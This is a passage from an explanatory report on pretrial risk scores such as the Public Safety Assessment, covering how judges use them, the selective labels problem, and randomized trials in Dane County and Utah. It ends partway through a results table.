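# Why risk scores can change judges' decisions without improving outcomes

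## What is a risk score, and how can it change decisions without improving them?

A risk score is a numerical estimate, computed from a person's record, of the chance of an unwanted event. In American criminal courts, the event is usually a new arrest or a missed court date, and a judge receives the score when deciding what happens to a defendant before trial. Some courts also use risk scores at sentencing and parole. By 2017, about one in five Americans lived in a jurisdiction with a validated pretrial tool, according to Pretrial Justice Institute figures that Hamer (2019) reported for the Wisconsin Center for Investigative Journalism.

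Risk scores are meant to help judges forecast what defendants will do. Judges have little time to make these forecasts, and a formula weighs the same facts the same way every time. Better forecasts should lead to better decisions, and so to fewer missed court dates, fewer new arrests or fewer people in jail.

### The first hearing after arrest

Researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab watched several sessions of these hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where they were running a randomized trial of a risk score. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes a secure courtroom attached to the county jail. On a typical afternoon, 20 to 40 people have hearings there in 90 to 150 minutes, and each hearing lasts three to seven minutes. A court commissioner does the judge's job at this stage.

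At this hearing, the judge chooses between two kinds of bond and does not decide guilt. With a signature bond, the defendant pays nothing up front and signs a promise to return. If he breaks the promise, he owes a stated sum, though the county rarely tries to collect it. With cash bail, he must deposit the money before he can leave, and Wisconsin has no commercial bondsmen to put it up for him. State law also allows judges to hold someone without bail, but the procedure is so burdensome that Greiner and colleagues found no record of anyone trying it. A judge who wants something other than near-automatic release therefore sets cash bail, knowing that a high amount may keep the defendant in jail until the case ends. She can also add conditions such as drug testing or GPS monitoring.

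The judge has little information. Her screen shows the charges and a police affidavit. A prosecutor summarizes the incident and the defendant's criminal record from a file that a colleague put together. A public defender describes the defendant's job, family and years in the county, often from a one-page form that an assistant filled in at the jail that morning. The defendant does not usually address the court.

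Hamer followed one such case. Eddie Armstrong had spent 11 days in the jail and had missed a court date. He also had three pending misdemeanor cases, one of them over a violent fight with his fiancé. The commissioner's printout from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used pretrial instrument, recommended a signature bond. The commissioner called the case "a close call" but said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment," and Armstrong went home.

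In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) judge a bail decision by what the defendant would do if released on a signature bond. A false negative is granting a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a new crime. A false positive is demanding cash from someone who would have done neither. Only false negatives can be observed, because once the judge demands cash, nobody can see how the defendant would have behaved without that demand.

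Even a visible outcome can be hard to classify. Armstrong came to court two months later with no new crimes on his record. In October he missed a morning sentencing hearing but came that afternoon, blaming a scheduling mix-up. The judge had prepared an arrest warrant but cancelled it. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) tells court staff to ignore an earlier missed date if the court withdrew the warrant the same day. Under that rule, Armstrong's absence would probably not count as a missed court date, and the commissioner's decision would not be an error. Under a stricter rule, the absence would count and the decision would be a false negative.

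### How the Public Safety Assessment works

Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, funded the development of the PSA. Anyone can check the PSA's arithmetic because the points are public. COMPAS, the other instrument that dominates public debate, belongs to a private company, Equivant, which provides little documentation of how COMPAS works, according to *Man and Machine* (2026), Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review of research on algorithms in court. Staff fill in the PSA from administrative records of a person's adult criminal and court history. The scoring manual forbids them to use juvenile records or anything the defendant says in an interview. The PSA does not use race or gender.

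The tool calculates three separate totals from nine factors, two of which have a variant. The points below come from *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), an explainer by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research for courts that use the tool.

| Factor | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current charge is violent and defendant is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 more |
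| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more | – |
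| Missed court date more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to jail or prison | – | 2 | – |
| Highest possible total | 7 | 13 | 7 |

The PSA then converts the first two totals to scores from 1 to 6, where 6 is the highest risk. For missed court dates, no points give a 1, one point a 2, two points a 3, three or four points a 4, five or six points a 5, and seven points a 6. The scale for new arrests has wider bands. For example, three or four points give a 3, and nine to thirteen points give a 6. The total for violent arrests becomes a yes-or-no flag, which is "yes" at four or more points.

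An invented defendant is 30, with one pending charge, one missed court date last year and no convictions. For missed court dates, the pending charge adds 1 point and the missed date adds 2, and the total of 3 converts to a score of 4. For new arrests, they add 3 points and 1 point, and the total of 4 converts to a score of 3. If his current charge is violent, he has 3 points toward the flag, one short of the number required. Armstrong's printout shows the same results, a 4, a 3 and no flag. A second missed date in the past two years would raise the two scores to 5 and 4.

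Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* explains that the PSA alone does not direct a judge to do anything, and that each jurisdiction writes its own rule for turning scores into advice. The rule is usually a grid with one score along each side. Dane County's version produced one of four recommendations: a signature bond, cash bail of up to $500, cash bail of $501 to $2,500, or cash bail above $2,500. The City of New Orleans sorts people into five risk levels and moves a defendant up one level if the violence flag is present. The scores are calculated the same way everywhere, but the advice depends on local policy, law and budgets.

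The advice does not bind the judge, and judges should sometimes depart from it, which is called an override. For example, a 19-year-old arrested for a first-degree violent offense, with no record, gets the lowest score for missed court dates, a 2 for new arrests and no flag. The matrix guide mentions this problem and suggests that courts add guidance for serious charges. It also recommends that judges consider what the lawyers, victims and witnesses report and how the defendant lives. Some of this is private information, meaning relevant facts that are available to the judge but not to the algorithm. But the same guide warns courts to limit the situations in which judges override the recommendation, because too many exceptions would defeat the purpose of the grid.

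### From score to outcome

A risk score can fail to improve outcomes at any of three steps: it may not change what a judge believes about the defendant, the new belief may not change her decision, or the new decision may not change what happens afterwards.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi model the risk score and the judge's belief as two predictions. The instrument turns recorded facts X, such as age and prior convictions, into a prediction f(X). The judge forms her own prediction g(X, U, ε) from the same record, facts U that the instrument doesn't include (their examples are remorse and a gang tattoo), and noise ε, such as the defendant's demeanor or her own fatigue. A judge who used the score ideally would still consider U but be less influenced by ε.

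In practice, the score may not change her belief. The prosecutor's file already lists some prior convictions and missed court dates, so she might learn little from a number based on the same record. She might also distrust the score or misread it. Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)* lists a success rate beside every score, and the highest score for new arrests corresponds to a 70 percent chance of staying arrest-free. A judge who sees only "6 out of 6" could easily imagine a much lower chance. If the score is misleading about this particular person, it may also make her belief less accurate.

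A judge's decision depends on her threshold, the law and her other aims, as well as on how risky she thinks the defendant is. If her estimate of the chance that a defendant will miss court rises from 20 to 25 percent, but she demands cash only above 40 percent, her decision stays the same. Wisconsin law allows judges to set bail only as high as needed to bring the defendant back to court, so a high score for new crime should not raise the amount at all. Strict judges also accept more false positives to avoid releasing someone dangerous, while lenient judges make the opposite trade-off. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that a judge may care about retribution or deterrence, which no forecast of the defendant's behavior can settle.

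The last link is between the decision and the outcome, and it is weaker than it appears. Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that some defendants who get cash bail pay it and go free, while some with signature bonds stay in jail because immigration or other authorities have asked the jail to hold them. It is also not obvious that having money at stake changes whether a person comes to court.

Because the links are separate, so are the questions that researchers can ask about a tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish three:

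- Does the tool predict? This concerns the instrument alone: how close its forecasts come to what defendants go on to do, and whether they hold up in other places and for other groups.
- Does it beat the judge? A tool can predict fairly well and still do no better than an experienced judge who works without it.
- Does it help the judge? Here the comparison is between a judge who has the score and a judge who does not.

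Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A formula that would outperform judges if it made the decisions alone may improve nothing as advice, because judges may ignore it or follow it in the wrong cases. The review compares the sequence to drug testing, where early trials establish basic safety, middle trials compare the drug with a placebo or current practice, and only late trials measure its effect on clinical outcomes. A court that introduces a score because it passed a validation study has answered only the first question.

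### Four measures and an example

Much confusion about risk scores comes from treating four different quantities as one. Two of them are influence and agreement. Influence is the change in decisions caused by showing the score. Agreement is the share of decisions that match the recommendation, whether or not the score affected them. Agreement can be high even without influence. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that judges in Dane County who had not seen the recommendation still matched it in about 70 percent of cases. Armstrong's commissioner agreed with the PSA, but one hearing isn't enough to tell whether it influenced him, because that depends on what he would have ordered without seeing it.

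Accuracy is the share of decisions that fit what the person would have done if released without cash bail. A false positive lowers it as much as a false negative. Benefit is an improvement in outcomes that people care about, such as fewer missed court dates, fewer rearrests or less time in jail.

In this invented example, a risk score changes a judge's decisions without making them more accurate overall. The judge first decides 100 defendants' cases without seeing a score. She decides 65 correctly, and 70 of her decisions happen to match what the score would have recommended. She then sees the scores for the same 100 people and switches 12 decisions to match the recommendations. Six of the switches correct errors and six create new ones.

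The score changes the decision for 12 people, which raises the judge's agreement with it from 70 to 82. Six of those changes correct a mistake and six introduce one, so accuracy stays at 65. A court administrator who tracked only agreement would report that the judge was using the new tool, but would not see that the judge was wrong as often as before.

The tool in this example could be more accurate than the judge and still not help her. Suppose that in the 30 cases where she and the recommendation originally disagreed, the recommendation was right 18 times and she was right 12 times. Since she was originally right in 65 cases overall, both must have been right in 53 of the 70 cases where they agreed. The recommendation alone would therefore be right in 53 + 18 = 71 cases. It didn't help her because she followed it in only 12 of the 30 disagreements, and chose those 12 poorly. If all 12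 had been among the 18 cases where the recommendation was right, she would have been right in 77 cases, more than the tool alone or she herself had been without it.

The errors can also fall on different people even when their total is unchanged. If all 12 switches went from a signature bond to cash bail, there are six fewer false negatives and six more false positives, so six people who would have caused no trouble now have to find money or stay in jail. Even the six corrected errors may bring no benefit. Those six people would have missed court or been arrested again on a signature bond, and if they pay the bail and do the same thing anyway, the judge has classified them correctly without preventing the missed court date or arrest.

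When a court gives its judges risk scores, their decisions can move toward the scores while as many people as before miss court, get arrested again and wait in jail. The puzzle is why the decisions would change without changing these results.

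## How can researchers tell influence from benefit?

Courts can easily count how often judges follow or override a risk score's recommendation, because their files hold both the recommendation and the decision. But these rates don't show whether the judges decided well. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, found that judges who did better than the algorithm and judges who did worse overrode it at similar rates.

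Researchers can measure a score's influence by randomly choosing which hearings get it, then comparing how often judges agree with its recommendation in each group. Randomization makes the two groups alike on average in every other way, so a gap in agreement comes from the score. In the Dane County trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that judges agreed with the PSA's recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it. The share of signature bonds was nearly the same in both groups, so comparing release rates would not have revealed this influence. The 5.6 points are a net figure. If 8 decisions in 100 move toward the recommendation and 2 move away from it, agreement rises by only 6 points.

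Laboratory researchers often use a finer measure, the weight of advice. A participant makes an estimate, sees the advice and estimates again. The weight is the change in her estimate divided by the distance between her first estimate and the advice. If she starts at a 20 percent chance of rearrest, sees a score of 40 percent and settles on 30 percent, the weight is 10/20, or 0.5. The weight doesn't measure whether her estimate became more accurate. Her second estimate is better than her first if the true rate for such defendants is 35 percent, but worse if it is 15 percent.

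To measure benefit, researchers can compare new arrests, missed court dates and nights in jail between the two groups. But judges could reduce new arrests simply by keeping more people in jail. To find out whether the score made judges better at choosing whom to release, researchers have to count two kinds of error: releasing people who go on to miss court or be arrested again, and jailing people who would have done neither. They can't observe the second kind, because they don't see what a jailed person would have done if released.

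### What the judge's decision hides

The table sorts defendants by what the judge decides and by what they would do on a signature bond. "Released" here means released without cash bail.

| | Would stay out of trouble if released | Would get arrested again if released |
|---|---|---|
| Judge releases | Correct release (visible) | False negative (visible) |
| Judge demands cash | False positive (hidden) | Correct restriction (hidden) |

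Researchers know how many people are in the bottom row but not how many are in each of its two cells, which is known as the selective labels problem. Even people who pay bail and go free might have acted differently if they had been released without having to pay.

This problem occurs wherever a decision determines which outcomes can be observed. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering it as a graduate student while advising a company that made small loans. When a loan officer approved a loan that the algorithm would have refused, the repayment records showed who was right, but when the officer refused a loan that the algorithm would have approved, there was no repayment record to check.

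Researchers cannot safely assume that restricted defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same criminal record, because the judge may have had a reason to treat them differently. Suppose two men have identical PSA scores, and the judge releases the one whose employer came to court but requires cash bail from the one whose police affidavit describes threats. The first man's good behavior is a poor guide to what the second would have done without the bail requirement. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that evaluations that ignore such unrecorded reasons can mislead.

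Correcting for missing outcomes can fail even if the judge has no private information. If judges never release people with a certain record, researchers have no released defendants to compare them with. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for selective samples often don't work here. They propose that when experts would almost all detain a certain kind of defendant, researchers fill in the missing outcome as a bad one. That may be reasonable for training an algorithm, but it is much less useful for evaluating judges because it assumes that they are right whenever they agree.

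Other researchers accept a range instead of a single answer. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact results only if the recorded facts account for any link between the decision and the missing outcome, and if every kind of defendant has some chance of release. If judges act on facts outside the record, it gives only partial answers, and only for certain ways of weighing errors.

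### How a randomized trial gets around the problem

Ben-Michael and colleagues showed that researchers can calculate how much a score changes the number of errors a judge makes, even without knowing that number. The method requires a trial that randomizes whether the judge sees the score, and the score must affect defendants only through her decision.

Suppose a trial has two arms of equal size, and the judge sees the risk score only in the treatment arm. N is the number of people in an arm who would stay out of trouble if released on a signature bond. Random assignment makes N the same in both arms, apart from chance differences. The score can't change N, because N depends on what people would do on a signature bond, whether or not they get one.

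The judge either releases each of these N people, which is a correct release (CR), or demands cash, which is a false positive (FP). Therefore:

- Control arm: N = CR₀ + FP₀
- Treatment arm: N = CR₁ + FP₁

Subtracting one line from the other removes N:

FP₁ − FP₀ = CR₀ − CR₁

The left side is the change in false positives, which nobody can observe. The right side contains only people whom the judge released and who stayed out of trouble, and the court's records show how many there were. (The journal version of the paper has the wrong sign in this step, but its theorem is correct.) False negatives (FN) are visible in both arms, so the change in total error is:

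(FN₁ − FN₀) − (CR₁ − CR₀)

In words, it is the change in "released and rearrested" minus the change in "released and not rearrested."

Here is an invented trial with 1,000 people in each arm. The last four rows try out two different values of N.

| | Control | Treatment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 750 | 740 | −10 |
| Released and rearrested (false negatives) | 200 | 198 | −2 |
| Released and not rearrested | 550 | 542 | −8 |
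| False positives if N is 700 | 150 | 158 | +8 |
| Total errors if N is 700 | 350 | 356 | +6 |
| False positives if N is 600 | 50 | 58 | +8 |
| Total errors if N is 600 | 250 | 256 | +6 |

Without the score, the judge makes either 350 or 250 errors, depending on a number that nobody knows. With the score, she releases ten fewer people, of whom two would have been rearrested and eight would not. She therefore makes six more errors in either case, and total error rises by 0.6 percentage points. A court that looked only at rearrests among released defendants would see two fewer and might call the score a success.

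D'Amour shows that the same result follows from two figures that many evaluators already collect. The change in total error equals twice the change in false negatives minus the change in the number released. In the example, that is 2 × (−2) − (−10) = 6.

Adding up the errors gives equal weight to a needless demand for cash and the release of someone who is then arrested again. Ben-Michael and colleagues let the reader choose another weight, w, for a false positive. The change in weighted error is then −2 + 8w, which is zero when w is 0.25. The score in this example improves decisions only for someone who thinks one new arrest is worse than four needless demands for cash. D'Amour adds that the two kinds of error often hurt different people. In lending, a bad loan loses the company money, while a wrongful refusal hurts a reliable applicant.

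### How the assumptions can fail

The calculation requires scored and unscored groups that differ only by chance, so it depends on how the court runs the trial. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure used in Dane County. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff gave the judge a PSA printout if the last digit was even. Only the clerk knew which numbers were coming, so prosecutors couldn't steer a case into one group. If a court instead prepared scores for its most serious cases first, N would differ between the groups and would no longer cancel. Every kind of case also needs a chance of landing in either group. A court that always showed the score in felony cases would have no unscored felonies for comparison.

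The score must also affect the defendant only through the judge's decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that this could fail if the judge tells the defendant what the PSA recommended and the defendant behaves differently as a result. It could also fail because they record each decision only as a signature bond or cash bail, leaving out conditions such as drug testing and monitoring. If a high score leads judges to add GPS monitoring to signature bonds, released defendants in the two arms will face different conditions. The monitored group might then have fewer new arrests even if the judges were no better at choosing whom to release.

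The third danger is that one hearing influences another. The same judges decide cases with and without the score, and after hundreds of printouts a judge might start weighing old convictions the way the PSA does. Her decisions without the score would become more like her decisions with it, and the trial would understate the score's effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues use only each person's first arrest in the study to make it more credible that hearings don't influence each other, but a judge could still learn from other people's cases. They also cite evidence from the earlier analysis by Imai and colleagues that is consistent with the assumption.

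The method has a great advantage over the repairs described above because it requires no assumptions about how judges reach their decisions. N cancels even when an affidavit, a defendant's demeanor or a bad mood influences the judge.

More accurate decisions don't always bring a benefit, because some defendants would offend under either decision. Imai and colleagues call these defendants "risky." They call those who would offend only if released "preventable," and those who would offend under neither decision "safe." Researchers need stronger assumptions to tell risky defendants from preventable ones, because they can't observe the same person under both decisions. Imai and colleagues also lacked some of the judge's information, so they tested how much their results would change if unrecorded facts had influenced both the decision and the outcome.

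### Why an algorithm that decides alone is harder to judge

In this kind of trial, a judge makes every decision. Researchers can work out what the algorithm would have decided in each case, but they can't always see what outcome that decision would have led to.

In the control arm of 1,000 people, the judge released 750 and demanded cash from the other 250. Suppose the algorithm would have demanded cash from 200 of the 750, and 70 of those 200 were rearrested. It would have avoided 70 false negatives but created 130 false positives, a net increase of 60 errors. Suppose it would also have released 80 of the 250. Nobody knows how many of those 80 would have been rearrested if released. If none would have been, the algorithm would correct 80 of the judge's errors and make 20 fewer errors overall. If all of them would have been, it would make 140 more. The data are therefore consistent with an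 error rate anywhere from 2 percentage points lower than the judge's to 14 points higher.

The treatment arm can narrow this range. In the control arm, the algorithm would release 630 people, made up of the 80 and another 550 whom the judge also released. Of those 550, 420 stayed out of trouble. The treatment arm should contain about 630 similar people. Suppose the judge, seeing the score, releases more of them, and 442 stay out of trouble. Then at least 442 of the 630 people in the control arm would have stayed out of trouble if released, including at least 22 of the 80 whose outcomes are unknown. In the worst case, the algorithm now makes 96 more errors than the judge instead of 140.

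The range shrinks as judges and the algorithm agree more about whom to release, because fewer people fall into the unknown group. Ben-Michael and colleagues can apply the method to any algorithm they can run on the old case files, even one no court has used. They tested the PSA and a large language model, Llama3, and the ranges were narrow enough for them to conclude that both would result in needless cash bail more often than the judges' decisions did.

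### Measuring whether judges follow the score in the right cases

A judge can misuse a score by following it too rarely, too often, or in the wrong cases. Researchers can separate these mistakes using decision-theoretic measures of reliance, which compare her results with the best she could have achieved.

In the earlier example of 100 cases, the judge and the recommendation disagreed in 30. The recommendation was right in 18 of those, and the judge was right in the other 12. If she had followed it in exactly those 18, she would have made 83 correct decisions overall. She followed it only 12 times, so she could have made at most 77, a loss of six. She actually made 65, losing another 12 because she chose the wrong cases in which to follow it. Training her to trust the score more would not address this larger problem.

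A fair standard is the best that anyone could do with the information available at the hearing, since perfect choices require hindsight. If nothing in the courtroom distinguishes the 18 cases from the 12, the best policy is to follow the recommendation every time, which gives 71 correct decisions. The judge then falls 6 decisions short of the fair standard, compared with 18 short of perfect choices. Whether people can tell the two kinds of case apart is therefore central to measuring their reliance. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, a study of people who saw a model's predictions, reports that the ability to detect when a model will help is closely associated with the ability to forecast accurately.

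Measuring reliance is easier in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows the right answer to every question. In court, researchers cannot mark all 30 disagreements as right or wrong because some outcomes are hidden. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore use their trial to estimate for which combinations of scores the judge makes fewer errors when she sees the recommendation. They also look for cases in which she should follow it. To be cautious, they replace the judge with the algorithm only if it would do better even at the unfavorable end of the range.

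### What researchers can learn without a trial

Most courts that use risk scores never randomize which cases get them, but many assign cases to judges more or less at random. Each judge then sees a similar mix of defendants. Some judges are much more lenient than others and release defendants whom stricter judges would detain, so researchers can see how such defendants behave after release.

Lakkaraju and colleagues used a method called contraction in the 2017 work that named the selective labels problem. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes it as a heuristic that compares algorithms with judges of differing leniency. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and a strict judge releases 700 of a similar 1,000. The researcher takes the lenient judge's 900 and removes the 200 with the highest risk scores. The remaining 700 all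 have known outcomes, so she can compare their rearrests with those of the strict judge's 700. The lenient judge has already detained 100 people, so the comparison isn't purely between a judge and an algorithm. The method also can't test an algorithm that would release more people than the most lenient judge does.

A judge who releases fewer people will usually see fewer rearrests, even if she is bad at predicting them. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she releases 70 percent of defendants, they set the algorithm's cutoff to release 70 percent too, then compare misconduct rates among those released. A judge who overrides the score only because she is stricter than its designers will match the algorithm exactly. A judge who ranks defendants differently will do better or worse, depending on whether her ranking is more accurate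 than the algorithm's.

The algorithm would release some people whom the judge detained, so the misconduct rate among the people it would release is only partly known. Angelova and colleagues estimate that rate by extending a trend across judges. For example, suppose one judge releases 80 percent of defendants below a certain score, and 12 percent of those released commit misconduct. Another judge releases 90 percent, and the misconduct rate is 14 percent. A straight line through those points gives a rate of 16 percent for a judge who releases everyone.

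The result depends heavily on this last step. When Angelova and colleagues dropped the extrapolation and instead assumed the best and worst possible behavior for every detained defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 percent. Their main results were similar with differently shaped trends, and also when they extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and calculated a range for the remaining defendants. The method also assumes that all judges are trying to prevent misconduct. In the city they studied, the law allows no other aim for bail decisions, but a judge who cared most about violent crime could still look unskilled on a measure that gives a missed court date the same weight as a violent crime.

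Even if all these assumptions hold, the comparison doesn't show whether the score helped, because all the judges in that city received it. The study can show whether they did better or worse than the algorithm would have done alone, but not how they would have decided without the score.

Researchers can also isolate influence by comparing defendants near a cutoff. The city's instrument gives each defendant between 0 and 73 points for the risk of missing court, then reduces the total to a score from 1 to 6. Judges see only the final score. Two defendants whose totals fall just either side of a boundary are almost equally risky, but they can get different recommendations. If judges treat them very differently, the recommendation is the likely reason. Angelova and colleagues found that release rates fell sharply where the recommendation switched from release to detention. Researchers can then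 check whether misconduct also jumps at the boundary. That would measure the effect of releasing more people near the boundary, which might not apply to defendants with much higher or lower scores. It wouldn't measure the value of the whole tool, because judges had scores for the defendants on both sides.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. This is strong evidence that recommendations influence judges, and it suggests that they do so separately from the predictions behind them. But a change in decisions alone doesn't show whether the decisions were better.

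Researchers can also compare hearings just before and just after a court introduces a score. A sudden change in decisions is probably due to the score, unless something else changed at the same time. Courts often introduce scores as part of a wider bail reform, and new rules on cash bail or a new police policy could produce the same change. If several counties introduce scores at different times, researchers can use those that haven't started yet to estimate what would have happened without the score, as long as the counties were following similar trends beforehand.

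### How to read a null result

A null result means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a large one. In the invented trial, total error rose by 0.6 percentage points, but a simple 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.3 points to a rise of 7.5, so the score could have prevented as many as 63 errors per 1,000 defendants or caused as many as 75.

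The interval is so wide partly because N cancels only on average. If 30 percent of defendants would be rearrested after release, two random groups of 1,000 will typically differ by about 20 such people by chance, more than three times the six errors that the trial found. Researchers can reduce this noise by adjusting for age, prior convictions and other recorded facts. Ben-Michael and colleagues do this, and describe their estimates as relatively precise. Imai and colleagues published counts for the 1,891 cases from the first year of the Dane County trial. Without adjustment, those counts give an interval for rearrest errors from about 9 points fewer to 5.5 points more.

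Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. It is usually much higher for influence than for benefit, because a score can change outcomes only by changing decisions, and many changed decisions don't affect the outcome. Suppose that a score leads judges to demand cash from 60 more defendants per 1,000, and that this prevents a new arrest for one in five of them. The share released falls from 75 to 69 percent, and the share rearrested falls from 28 to 26.8 percent. A trial with 1,000 people in each arm has about an 85 percent chance of detecting the change in decisions, but only about a 9 percent chance of detecting the change in arrests. The trial would need nearly 22,000 people in each arm to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change in arrests.

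A trial of ordinary size can therefore show influence but no benefit even if the score does some good. A null result is more informative if the researchers decide in advance how large an improvement would justify using the score. If a court wants at least 3 fewer errors per 100 defendants, an interval from 1 fewer to 2 more is good evidence against using the score, while an interval from 9 fewer to 5 more is too wide to tell whether the score helps enough.

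Even a precise null result is only an average, so a score could help judges with one group of defendants and mislead them about another, with the two effects cancelling out. The result also depends on what information judges already had. The Dane County trial measured only what the PSA added to the police affidavit and the lawyers' accounts. Judges who know less about defendants might gain more from the same score.

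## What happened when judges were given scores at random?

Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran randomized trials of the PSA in Dane County and in four Utah counties. In both places, seeing the PSA's recommendations made judges somewhat more likely to follow them but did not detectably change new arrests. The results were similar even though Dane County's judges were more lenient than the PSA and heard lawyers argue each case, while Utah's judges were much harsher and decided alone from a file.

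### How the Dane County trial worked

Dane County began using the PSA in April 2017, practiced for a month, and then randomized hearings until the end of 2019. The trial covered people who were still in jail at their first hearing. It excluded people the police had cited rather than arrested and people who had already paid the standard bail for a misdemeanor. Greiner and colleagues analyzed the first year's 2,262 hearings in an interim report. Seven in ten defendants faced a felony charge, and four in five were men. About 44 percent were Black, compared with about 5 percent of county residents. The county tried a risk score partly because it was concerned about racial disparities.

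The county randomized each hearing separately, so someone with two arrests could have a score at one hearing and none at the next. The software would not print a score for an odd-numbered case, and the clerk usually read the case number aloud, so everyone in the courtroom knew whether there should be a printout. Greiner and colleagues believe that only a few cases ended up in the wrong group.

The printout listed the scores, the recommendation, and the criminal-history events behind them. The prosecutor and the public defender also got copies, usually only minutes before the hearings began. The commissioner often asked the lawyers to explain why they wanted something different from the recommendation, and he usually mentioned the PSA when he announced his decision. If he forgot, a staff member reminded him. So the printout could affect what the lawyers argued as well as what the commissioner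 knew.

One commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the overwhelming majority of the cases. He told the researchers that he looked first at the score for missed court dates and the missed dates themselves, then at whether the defendant had another case pending, which the prosecutor didn't always know, and then at the score for new arrests. He paid little attention to the violence flag, and he doubted that much evidence supported the county's rule for turning scores into recommendations. But he called the PSA "the best tool I have" and believed it improved his decisions. He told a researcher that he would be "astonished" if it turned out to have no effect on missed court dates, new arrests or time in jail.

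The printout also affected how closely defendants were supervised, separately from its effect on the commissioner's choice of bond. When he referred a defendant to the county's pretrial services office, he rarely specified a level of supervision. In cases with a printout, the office used the level that the PSA's local rule recommended. In the other cases, it used its own judgment. A comparison of new arrests between the two groups therefore measures the combined effect of the scores, the lawyers' arguments about them, and the supervision that followed. This is a fair test of what the county introduced, but the effect on supervision weakens any calculation of the commissioner's errors, which assumes that the scores affect new arrests only through his decisions.

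During these years, Dane County also brought people to their first hearing sooner, stopped requiring drug tests for everyone, and began texting defendants reminders of their court dates. These changes applied to both groups, so they don't bias the comparison.

### The interim results

Greiner and colleagues found that the PSA's effect on the commissioner's decisions differed by score. Defendants with a 2 or 3 for new arrests got signature bonds more often if the commissioner saw the score, while those with a 4, 5 or 6 got them less often. These changes mostly cancelled out in the overall rate. The commissioner gave signature bonds in 68.9 percent of the hearings with a printout and 71.1 percent of those without one, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

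Defendants with a violence flag were 15 percentage points less likely to get a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout. He said he largely ignored the flag, so he may have been reacting to something else on the page. Flagged defendants tend to have long records, and the printout showed those records more clearly than the prosecutor's summary did.

Greiner and colleagues also reported that the PSA cut the variance in bail amounts by about half. This finding is weaker than it looks because the statistical test assumes that the amounts follow a bell curve, but most were zero and the largest was $1 million. Two additional bails of $1 million in the group without printouts would account for the whole difference.

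Imai and colleagues then analyzed only each person's first hearing in the same year, which left 1,891 cases. The commissioner gave 705 signature bonds in each group, and the researchers concluded that the PSA had "little overall impact" on his decisions. They also saw hints that it made him more lenient toward women and stricter toward men with high scores. In their counts, signature bonds rose from 79 to 84 percent among women and fell from 74 to 72 percent among men, but differences of this size often arise by chance in groups this small.

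Ben-Michael and colleagues reanalyzed these first hearings using slightly updated data and compared each decision with the PSA's recommendation. The percentages below come from the counts in the two papers.

| First hearings, first year of the trial | Without the PSA (943 cases) | With the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Signature bond when the PSA recommended one | 85.1% | 88.6% |
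| Signature bond when the PSA recommended cash | 56.7% | 48.4% |
| Signature bond overall | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New arrest | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent arrest | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The rise in agreement, 5.6 points with a standard error of 2.0, is too large to put down to chance. Agreement rose both when the PSA recommended a signature bond and when it recommended cash, but it rose more for cash. The commissioner was still more lenient than the PSA. With or without the printout, in about 70 percent of the cases where he disagreed with it, he gave a signature bond when it had recommended cash.

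None of the differences in defendants' behavior is statistically significant, and the changes in the commissioner's errors are also well within the range of chance. Comparing the two groups without adjusting for defendants' characteristics suggests that his errors about new arrests fell by 1.7 points, while his errors about missed court dates rose by 0.8 points and those about violent arrests by 2.0.

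These interim results could not rule out effects that the county would care about. Greiner and colleagues' confidence interval for missed court dates included changes of up to about 3.5 points in either direction. For time in jail, the interval ran from 10.5 fewer days per case to 2.9 more. The county had expected at least 3,000 qualifying hearings a year but had only about 2,200, so it extended the trial by six months. The interim report covered 12 of the trial's 30 months and half of the planned two-year follow-up. Greiner and colleagues described this as roughly 20 percent of the information they would eventually have.

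### The final results

The final findings came in January 2024. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, reported that the PSA had caused modest but statistically significant changes in decisions. Their example is the group of defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new arrests:

| Defendants with a 5 for new arrests | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
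|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
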